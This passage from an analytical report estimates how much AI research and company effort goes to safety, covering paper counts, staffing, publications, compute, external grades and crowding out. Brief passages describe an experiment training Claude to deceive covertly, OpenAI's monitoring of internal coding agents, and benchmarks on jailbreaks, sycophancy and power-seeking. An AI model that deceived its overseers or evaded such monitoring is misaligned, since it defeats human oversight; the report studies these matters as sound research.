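The false positive rate may well have risen since 2019, when few papers were about large language models. Many now are, and their abstracts often use words like "alignment" or "harmful" even when the main aim is better performance. A program that reads only the abstract could easily mistake some of these for safety papers. Still, for false positives to explain the whole increase since 2019, their rate would need to have grown from at most 0.33% to about 8%.

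Error rates from a test can also be misleading, because they depend on which papers are in the test. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of its test articles were about safety and that its model wrongly labelled about 13% of the others as safety. If the model were that inaccurate across all AI research, it would have labelled at least 13% of AI articles as safety, but it labelled only about 3%. The test presumably contained many articles that closely resembled safety research. Similarly, the keyword search in *Mind the Gap!* had a false positive rate of 41.3% for safety in a test with 225 papers, yet it kept only 12% of the full corpus.

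The best check would be to have people read a few hundred of the papers the classifier counted as safety in 2026. If its sensitivity is 80%, about a third of those papers should be misclassified at a false positive rate of 3%, but only about 3% at a rate of 0.3%.

### What paper counts miss

Companies don't publish all their research, and *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes them as increasingly keeping findings internal. Both the count of safety papers and the total are therefore missing some work. If companies are more willing to publish safety work than the methods behind their best models, 8.3% overestimates safety's share of all AI research, published or not.

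Conference counts also leave out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that gives some idea of how much. Its creator began with about 350 papers and collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the roughly 3,000 it had classified with confidence as safety papers. With later additions, the database holds nearly 4,000 papers. The three conferences accepted about 1,300 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, so even if the database includes all of them, about two-thirds of its papers must have come from elsewhere. Some of these may have reached a conference in 2026, and Claude may have used a broader definition of safety. But the database also misses a lot, because a citation search finds few blog posts.

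Every paper adds one to the count, however good or bad it is. The database's creator, a former trader who was new to the field, thinks that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics often write them to advance their careers. That is one person's impression, but it's hard to replace with a measurement. The three-conference study left out a proposed score for relevance to existential risk because language models judged relevance badly and even people sometimes disagreed about it. Citations are easier to count. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Citations are some evidence of a paper's quality, since other researchers found it worth mentioning, but they are not evidence that it reduced risk.

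The number of safety papers can also grow because people relabel existing work. Under Silva's rules, a paper on attacks against an ordinary image classifier counts as reliability research, while one on attacks against a large language model counts as safety research. A researcher who switches from the first to the second therefore adds to the growth of safety research, even if the methods stay much the same. The new work may be more useful for safety, but the field hasn't gained a researcher. Authors can also describe capabilities work as safety work, which raises the count without changing the research.

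Silva's breakdown by topic fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Robustness, safeguards, alignment training and similar work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, although the number of papers stayed about the same, at roughly six in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share fell because research on language models grew.

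The change in safety research's share also depends on which total it is divided by. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886%. Much of the new safety research studies these models, so its share of language-model papers has probably risen much less than its share of all machine-learning papers.

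## Measuring how AI companies divide their effort

Frontier AI companies publish little about how they split their staff, money and computing power between safety and everything else. Outsiders have tried to estimate the split from staff profiles, publications, promises about computing power and graded reviews. A company can appear to devote a lot to safety by any one of these measures and little by another.

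### Staff

For her March 2026 column, Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI about their staffing. They gave her no figures, so she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the full column, puts the four companies' combined workforce at more than 11,000, so about 3.4% of their staff work full-time on safety.

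Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety work, which included alignment, security and keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked for safety workers among fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws. Many bounty hunters don't work for the company, so including them makes the estimate too high.

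But a search of public profiles also misses people who don't describe their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the true number. Outsiders can't check this, but if another 1,000 people at the four companies each spent a day a week on safety, they would add 200 full-time equivalents to the 373.

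Six months earlier, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had put Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at only 85 full-time equivalents combined. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which also included people who keep existing products safe.

The 3.4% is a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Safety's share of research staff would be more useful for comparing safety research with capabilities research. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Safety makes up 5% of all staff and 10% of research staff. If the company then hires 1,000 salespeople, safety's share of all staff falls to 3.3%, while its share of research staff stays at 10%.

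Something like this is probably happening. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Unless safety hiring keeps up with sales hiring, Olson's percentage will fall at both companies, whatever happens in their research departments.

The draft treaty on superintelligence puts the number of researchers at top AI companies at roughly 5,000. If that is about right for these four companies, 373 safety staff would be 7.5% of the research staff. But some of the 373 aren't researchers. If only half are, the share drops to 3.7%, close to the initial estimate.

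Companies could settle much of this by disclosing how many people they assign to each kind of safety work. In the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked each company to describe its technical safety teams, separate product safety from longer-term research, and give the number of full-time equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no headcount. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported "10+" people, all in a centre that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

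Even an accurate headcount is a poor measure of how much a team achieves. Olson notes that about a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize. She cites this to show how few people tech companies assign to work they like to be praised for, but it also shows that 0.3% of a company's staff can produce its most celebrated result.

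### Publications

A company's publications are easier to observe than its staff's work. They also matter in themselves, because other researchers can build on a safety method only if the company publishes it.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) measured the share of each company's research output that was about safety, counting every post or paper equally. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke wanted to see whether the companies' output matched their reputations among people in AI safety. As he understood those reputations, Anthropic came first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, with the Chinese companies last. Anthropic's safety share trended downward. Finke hoped the decline wouldn't continue, but wasn't sure how much it meant.

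He thought the biggest fault in his analysis was giving every output the same weight, since a DeepMind paper and an OpenAI blog post can represent very different amounts of work. He suggested using preprints instead of blog posts, and perhaps weighting them by the number of authors. Weighting by authors could change the results a great deal. If a company publishes one safety paper with 20 authors and four capabilities papers with two authors each, safety makes up 20% of its papers but 71% of its authorships.

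The samples are also small. If Anthropic's 86 posts were a random sample and a third of them were about safety, the margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points. Splitting the posts evenly over three years would raise the margin for each year to about 17 points, so only a very steep trend would stand out.

One reply to Finke pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. This omission could explain the negative trend. If Anthropic's researchers increasingly post alignment results there, safety's share of the main site will fall while the amount of safety research rises. For example, 30 safety posts out of 86 would be 35%, but counting another 50 on the alignment blog would raise the share to 59%.

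Another reply was that companies rarely publish their work on frontier capabilities, which makes safety's share of their research look larger than it is. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects. It publishes half of the safety projects and 5% of the capabilities projects, so the public sees 50 safety papers and 45 capabilities papers. Safety then appears to be 53% of the company's research, when it is really 10%. If the company published 10% of its capabilities projects instead, safety's apparent share would fall to 36%, so a company can appear more focused on safety by publishing less of its capabilities work.

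In a study of leading companies and universities, Strauss and colleagues found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or about 12%, were on safety and reliability. A sample that large makes random error small, but it doesn't correct for the companies choosing which of their papers to release.

It also isn't obvious which papers belong to a company. Of the 107 safety papers that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* links to Google DeepMind, the company led only 42. Counting only papers each organization led, it comes behind the MATS fellowship, with 48, and Mila, a Quebec research institute, with 46. The larger number may better reflect how many projects the company's researchers contribute to, but it includes work that university researchers mostly did.

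### Computing power

A company commits more by giving safety researchers a share of its computing power than by publishing a blog post, because it can't use those chips at the same time to train its next model or serve customers. The size of that share also limits what researchers who run large experiments can find out.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Within a year, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

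Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, alignment's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company added chips, because the promise covered 20% of a fixed amount. Suppose OpenAI had reserved 20 of every 100 chips it had secured in 2023 for alignment throughout the four years. If its total supply doubled every year, alignment's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If the supply quadrupled every year, the share would fall to 0.3%. Fourfold growth is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives that rate for Anthropic's spending on computing.

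Outsiders would now struggle to check a promise like this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers, but knowing how much computing power went into one model wouldn't show how much the company used for safety experiments.

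A published percentage could also mislead. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a frontier-class reasoning model, which reviews their full conversations and actions. This monitoring is safety work and could use a lot of computing power, but it is closer to running a security department than to doing research. A company with many agents could report a sharp rise in safety computing without starting any new experiments.

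A low share of spending on safety isn't always a bad sign. Some safety researchers study small models or work on theory. Others study large models that the company has already paid to train for commercial reasons, and the safety budget won't include that cost.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. Its fourth and newest edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies. The Future of Life Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey.

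Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew about. They graded against absolute standards rather than ranking the companies, and they could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

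| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

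Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The Index covers things that counts of people or papers can't show, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can safely report problems. Finke called it a much better version of his own analysis. The Index is better for judging how responsibly a company behaves, but it doesn't measure how the company divides its effort.

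Only two of the 37 indicators deal directly with research: one covers the safety research a company publishes, and the other covers its support for outside researchers. Both are among the four indicators in the existential safety domain. If a reviewer weighted those four equally, published research would make up a quarter of one domain out of six, or 1/24 of the overall score. Raising that grade from an F to an A would add 0.17 points, less than the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores.

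A company's policies can also lower its grade while its research grows. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) leads with this finding. It is a good reason to trust a company less, but it isn't evidence of how many safety researchers the company has.

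Companies also score higher on the Index for being open. The five companies that answered the survey are the five with the highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps their scores directly, because survey participation is one of the indicators and the answers give reviewers more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

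Mistral, which came last, objected that the assessment framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some merit for the indicator on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, since a developer has little control over a model once people have downloaded it, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

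### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research. Three of them would also help outsiders compare how much effort companies put into safety and into capabilities, if the companies added some detail.

| Metric | What companies would report | What a safety comparison also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product, business and legal staff | Part-time safety work, and a split between product safety and longer-term research |
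| Distribution of computing | Computing used for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers | The purpose of the work at each stage |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | Separate figures for safety and for other research |

The extra detail matters most for computing. Chan and colleagues divide computing use by activity, and safety isn't one of the activities. An experiment could test a new way to detect deception or a new way to make a model better at coding. Unless a company also reported the purpose of each job, it could report all its computing use without showing the split between safety and capabilities.

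Some research serves both safety and capabilities, and companies will be tempted to call it safety. They could report it separately instead. If a company reported that 3% of its research spending went only to safety and another 12% served both, outsiders would know that safety's share was between 3% and 15%. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than giving a single number that depends on an undisclosed rule.

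Collecting the data shouldn't be very difficult. Chan and colleagues point out that companies already keep staff records, track computing closely for planning, and separate research costs for tax purposes. The main obstacle is that the figures, especially those for computing, are commercially sensitive because they would reveal a company's resources and priorities to its rivals. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and possibly publish only industry totals. These would show whether safety's share was rising or falling, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between employers or put pressure on the worst company.

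Someone would also have to check the numbers, because companies could define categories differently or misreport their figures. For example, a company that counts its spam filters as "safety" would appear to put more effort into safety than a similar company that doesn't. Chan and colleagues propose that independent groups corroborate the results, or that companies hire outsiders to collect the data with a standard method.

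Headcount will probably become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. A safety team that replaces ten people with a thousand AI agents will look smaller by headcount, even if it gets more done. Its computing spending should rise, though, which is a good reason to report headcount and capital share together.

### Two companies compared

Here are two invented companies, A and B. For simplicity, each researcher costs $1 million a year, and the only other research cost is computing.

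| Safety's share of | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 150 of 4,000 (3.8%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
| Research staff | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Publications | 36 of 60 (60%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Research computing | $50 million of $5 billion (1%) | $100 million of $2 billion (5%) |
| All research spending | $200 million of $6 billion (3.3%) | $164 million of $2.8 billion (5.9%) |

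Company A could advertise that 15% of its researchers work on safety and that most of its publications are about safety, a critic could reply that safety gets 1% of its research computing, and both would be right. Company A would look worse than Company B in a count like Olson's, because it has a big sales force, but much better in a count like Finke's, because it keeps its capabilities work private.

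Safety's share of all research spending is probably the best single guide to a company's priorities, since it covers both people and computing. By that measure, B gives safety more weight, but A spends $36 million more on it each year. The $364 million that the two companies spend together matters more than either percentage for judging how crowded the field is.

The capital shares suggest that A's safety team is short of computing. Computing makes up 83% of A's total research spending but only 25% of its safety spending. At B, the shares are 71% and 61%. A's safety researchers have about $330,000 of computing each, while its other researchers have $5.8 million each. Unless the safety team works mainly on theory or small models, another $10 million of computing would probably help it more than ten more researchers.

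## Whether capabilities work crowds out safety work

If a company gives safety 1% of its research computing, it is tempting to conclude that capabilities work has squeezed safety out. But the 1% only describes how the company divides what it has. Capabilities work crowds out safety work if the AI boom has left less safety work than there would otherwise have been:

amount crowded out = safety work without the boom − safety work with the boom

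Suppose a company had 100 researchers in 2020, 10 of them on safety, and has 2,000 in 2026, 100 of them on safety. Safety's share has halved from 10% to 5%, while the number of safety researchers has grown tenfold. Whether the AI boom crowded out safety work depends on how many safety researchers the company would have now without the boom, which nobody can observe. If it would have 30, the boom added 70. If it would have 150, because people who now train bigger models would have gone into safety, the boom crowded out 50. Safety's actual share is 5% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one happened.

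Safety's share of papers at the large machine-learning conferences has grown 25-fold since 2019, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the share might have grown even more if companies had hired fewer of the people who write safety papers. The AI boom could also make senior researchers scarcer while increasing funding and the number of junior researchers.

A boom in capabilities work could also hurt safety by leaving less time for safety research, even if it crowds none of that research out. If safety methods have to be ready before someone builds a dangerous system, a boom that doubles the number of safety researchers but halves the time they have leaves their total working years unchanged.

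### Pay and hiring

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million, according to *AI Spillover is Different* (2025). No safety non-profit can match that. Safety teams inside companies face competition too. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers, money and computing power, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

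Very few people get offers that large, so the effect on ordinary pay probably matters more. A non-profit with $3 million for salaries can employ 15 researchers at $200,000 each, but only seven if the market rate doubles. Higher pay shrinks the field only if budgets grow more slowly than pay, however. By the cautious count, safety philanthropy in 2026 is two and a half times what it was in 2025, which would be enough to employ 25% more people even if pay had doubled over the same year.

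More money helps less when there is nobody suitable to hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a shortage of senior operators and of people who know the field well, and large gaps in the published data. Crowding out could cause such a shortage, but so could rapid growth, since any field that has just grown quickly will be short of people with ten years' experience, whatever other employers pay.

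It would help to know where senior safety researchers go when they leave. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a week in February 2026 when one of them, Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic with plans to study poetry. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. In the same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader became "chief futurist". Neither case involved a better-paid job in capabilities research. But a handful of publicised departures is a poor sample, since it leaves out people who move quietly to another team.

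### Computing power

Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand has historically exceeded supply. Anthropic reports that during a sample week in July 2026, safety work got 6% of the computing for AI research and development, and 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

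These figures cover one week, so they show no trend. Even if safety's share of computing fell, safety could still get more of it as the total grew. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If safety's share of that spending had fallen by 70%, spending on safety would still have risen by 15%.

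OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better example of crowding out, because it reportedly got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised it. The team was clearly worse off than if OpenAI had kept its promise. But it may not have been worse off than if the boom had never happened, since OpenAI would then have owned far fewer chips.

Customers compete for chips as well. Gan models a company that gives 50% of its computing to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. In the model, the speed of capabilities research depends on the square root of its computing. Doubling safety's share to 10% by taking five points from capabilities research would therefore slow that research by only about 5% at a given capability level and date:

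√(45 ÷ 50) = 0.949

If the five points came from customers instead, capabilities would advance on the original schedule and customers would get less service. Gan finds that, for the same reduction in risk, taking chips from research hurts customers less than taking them from customer service if research uses more than about 64% of the computing. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. The shares and risks in the model are assumptions, so it can't show how much safety work companies have lost, but it suggests that a company could greatly increase safety computing without slowing down much.

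Outside the companies, chips are much scarcer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the gap between large companies and universities had widened. But a wider gap, like a falling share, doesn't mean that academics have fewer chips than before. The gap would also widen if companies got a thousand times more chips and an academic still had four.

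A safety researcher may still do less useful work if the behaviour she wants to study appears only in large models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best public model of the time on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and had a score for the model, though, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The study didn't test whether cost, access or slow publication caused the lag, and these weren't safety papers, so the link to crowding out is plausible but unproven.

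### Deadlines for releasing products

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had spent six months on OpenAI's GPT-4 were getting only days for its newer model, o3. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people and that the testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources.

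This is stronger evidence than a staffing ratio because it compares the same company before and after competition increased. But it covers pre-release testing rather than research, and OpenAI now has more releases to test. Tech Brew counted over 20 model updates in a year. If OpenAI once tested one model for 26 weeks and now tests 20 updates for a week each, testing time per model has fallen by 96%, but total testing time by only 23%.

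Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Its prospectus also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so its deadlines can move. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does. A filing meant to sell shares is a poor guide to what a company would do in an emergency, but this one gives managers a reason to defend the release schedule.

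### Researchers who leave universities

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the migration of AI researchers from universities to companies as well documented. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

A researcher who moves to a company may keep working on safety, and may do more of it with better models and more chips. But the kind of safety work may change, because corporate research tends to focus on alignment and on testing models before release, and gives less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias. The move could therefore increase safety research under a narrow definition but reduce it under one that includes those later problems.

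Teaching is probably the larger loss. A professor who joins a company may produce as many papers as before, but she no longer trains doctoral students. Paper counts wouldn't show this loss for several years.

### Concentration in one company

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the state of AI safety, argues that Anthropic now employs a majority of the field's talent when more skilled people count for more. In 2024, it says, Anthropic had only the largest share. The post gives no count, but the report's earlier figures allow a rough check. McAleese counted 560 technical full-time equivalents outside Anthropic, and Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at the company. For Anthropic to have a majority, its average safety employee would have to count for nearly five people elsewhere:

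560 ÷ 119 = 4.7

That could be true if top researchers achieve ten times as much as typical ones, but it's a lot to assume about a whole department. Anthropic says 119 is too low, and a higher number would make the claim easier to believe. Commenters objected that many safety organisations have no connection to Anthropic. One thought the claim was false for governance and policy but plausible for technical work.

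If a researcher leaves a non-profit for Anthropic's safety team, total safety work may not fall, so concentrating researchers at one company doesn't necessarily crowd out safety work. According to the post, concentration could even be good, since a leading company that cares about safety might use its lead to try safer but less competitive methods. But it could also mean that one company's mistakes about safety become most of the field's mistakes. Anthropic may also be unable to make good use of each extra person, in which case the move reduces useful safety work even though nobody has left the field.

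### The case that the boom helps safety

Much of today's safety research requires capable models. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a version of Claude that would answer questions normally while secretly using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes. The experiment needed a model that could write much more than a passable paragraph. Anthropic's founders used the need for capable models in safety research to justify building frontier models.

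Companies also pay for some safety work because customers want it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for safety experiments that no charity could afford.

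Alarm about AI also attracts people and money, and is one reason Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking. A later post in *Have we already lost?* adds that people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones. In 2024, the demonstrations of danger were mostly academic examples of tricking chatbots. By 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because it could exploit software flaws. The post also notes that most government AI safety institutes and company safety teams still exist, and many have expanded.

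For the field as a whole, I find this case more convincing than the case for crowding out, because no one would have written nearly a thousand conference papers on safety in 2026 if language models had stalled in 2019.

 

The growth is less reassuring for work that customers don't pay for. A business will notice if a model ignores its instructions, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The boom has probably increased total safety work but made senior researchers, frontier computing and time before a release harder to get.

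### The "Safetywashing" study

Some of that growth may be capabilities work labelled as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which explained about 71% of the variation, as each model's capabilities score.

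They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark in the table.

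| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
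| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' capabilities. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they recommend that researchers work on problems that making models larger won't solve.

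The choice of metric can matter as much as the research topic. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But their scores on the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had only 20.1%.

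The correlations show that more capable models get better safety scores, but not that safety research makes models more capable. They are also weak evidence about experiments that hold the model constant. For example, researchers use GPQA to test whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers from a stronger system, and they judge the method by how much it helps. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

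Later work on AI agents found more mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Overall accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. The researchers also found an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

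Other reviews find that capability helps with some safety problems and worsens others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or are more prone to misbehave on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that safety training reduced agents' vulnerabilities much more than general improvements would predict. So a good deal of safety work has benefits that scaling alone would not bring.

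### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about spillover in the other direction concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce the outputs people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards harder alignment problems. Christiano (2023) defends that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers needed a basic method before they could study how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals, such as debate, use the same components.

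Critics reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought other companies would have developed it anyway, and that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become.

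Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that range and guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate to three to ten weeks.

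Their main remaining disagreement was whether OpenAI could have built a similar product without RLHF. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early chatbot, which he thought was trained with the next best method and was not commercially viable. But his account of how Microsoft trained it relied on another writer's guess. A more direct comparison is between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained on examples, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, though commenters noted that OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

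Whether RLHF was worth it depends on its benefits as well as its costs. If it brought dangerous AI forward by four weeks, a field of 1,100 people would lose about 85 person-years of work:

1,100 × 4 ÷ 52 = 85

RLHF would then have to be worth more than 85 person-years of other safety research for its benefit to exceed its harm. That threshold is fairly low for a method that many later alignment experiments build on, but it would be much higher if ChatGPT also started a race that made companies less careful. If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, both the harm and the benefit are smaller.

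### What would settle the question

A sudden change in pay would offer the best test. Researchers could compare how often technical safety staff moved to capabilities jobs before and after Meta's 2025 offers, using governance staff as a comparison group because Meta had less reason to recruit them. Suppose the annual rate rose from 4% to 10% among technical staff and from 4% to 6% among governance staff. The offers would then account for about four percentage points:

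(10 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 4

Among 600 technical researchers, that is 24 people a year. Losing them would count as lasting crowding out only if their employers couldn't replace them with similarly skilled people.

Methods for tracking job and subfield changes already exist. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) tracks job moves between firms and compares AI workers' moves with those of other workers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels computer scientists each year by the subfield in which they publish most and records a move when the label changes. Adding a safety label would show whether researchers leave safety for capabilities research, but would miss those who stop publishing when they join a company.

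Companies would need to publish weekly figures for the share and amount of computing power that goes to safety, rather than figures for one week in July. If safety computing fell before each major release but later got enough extra computing time to make up the loss, deadlines would only be delaying the work. Otherwise, they would be crowding it out.

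## Why applicants are turned away while organisations cannot hire
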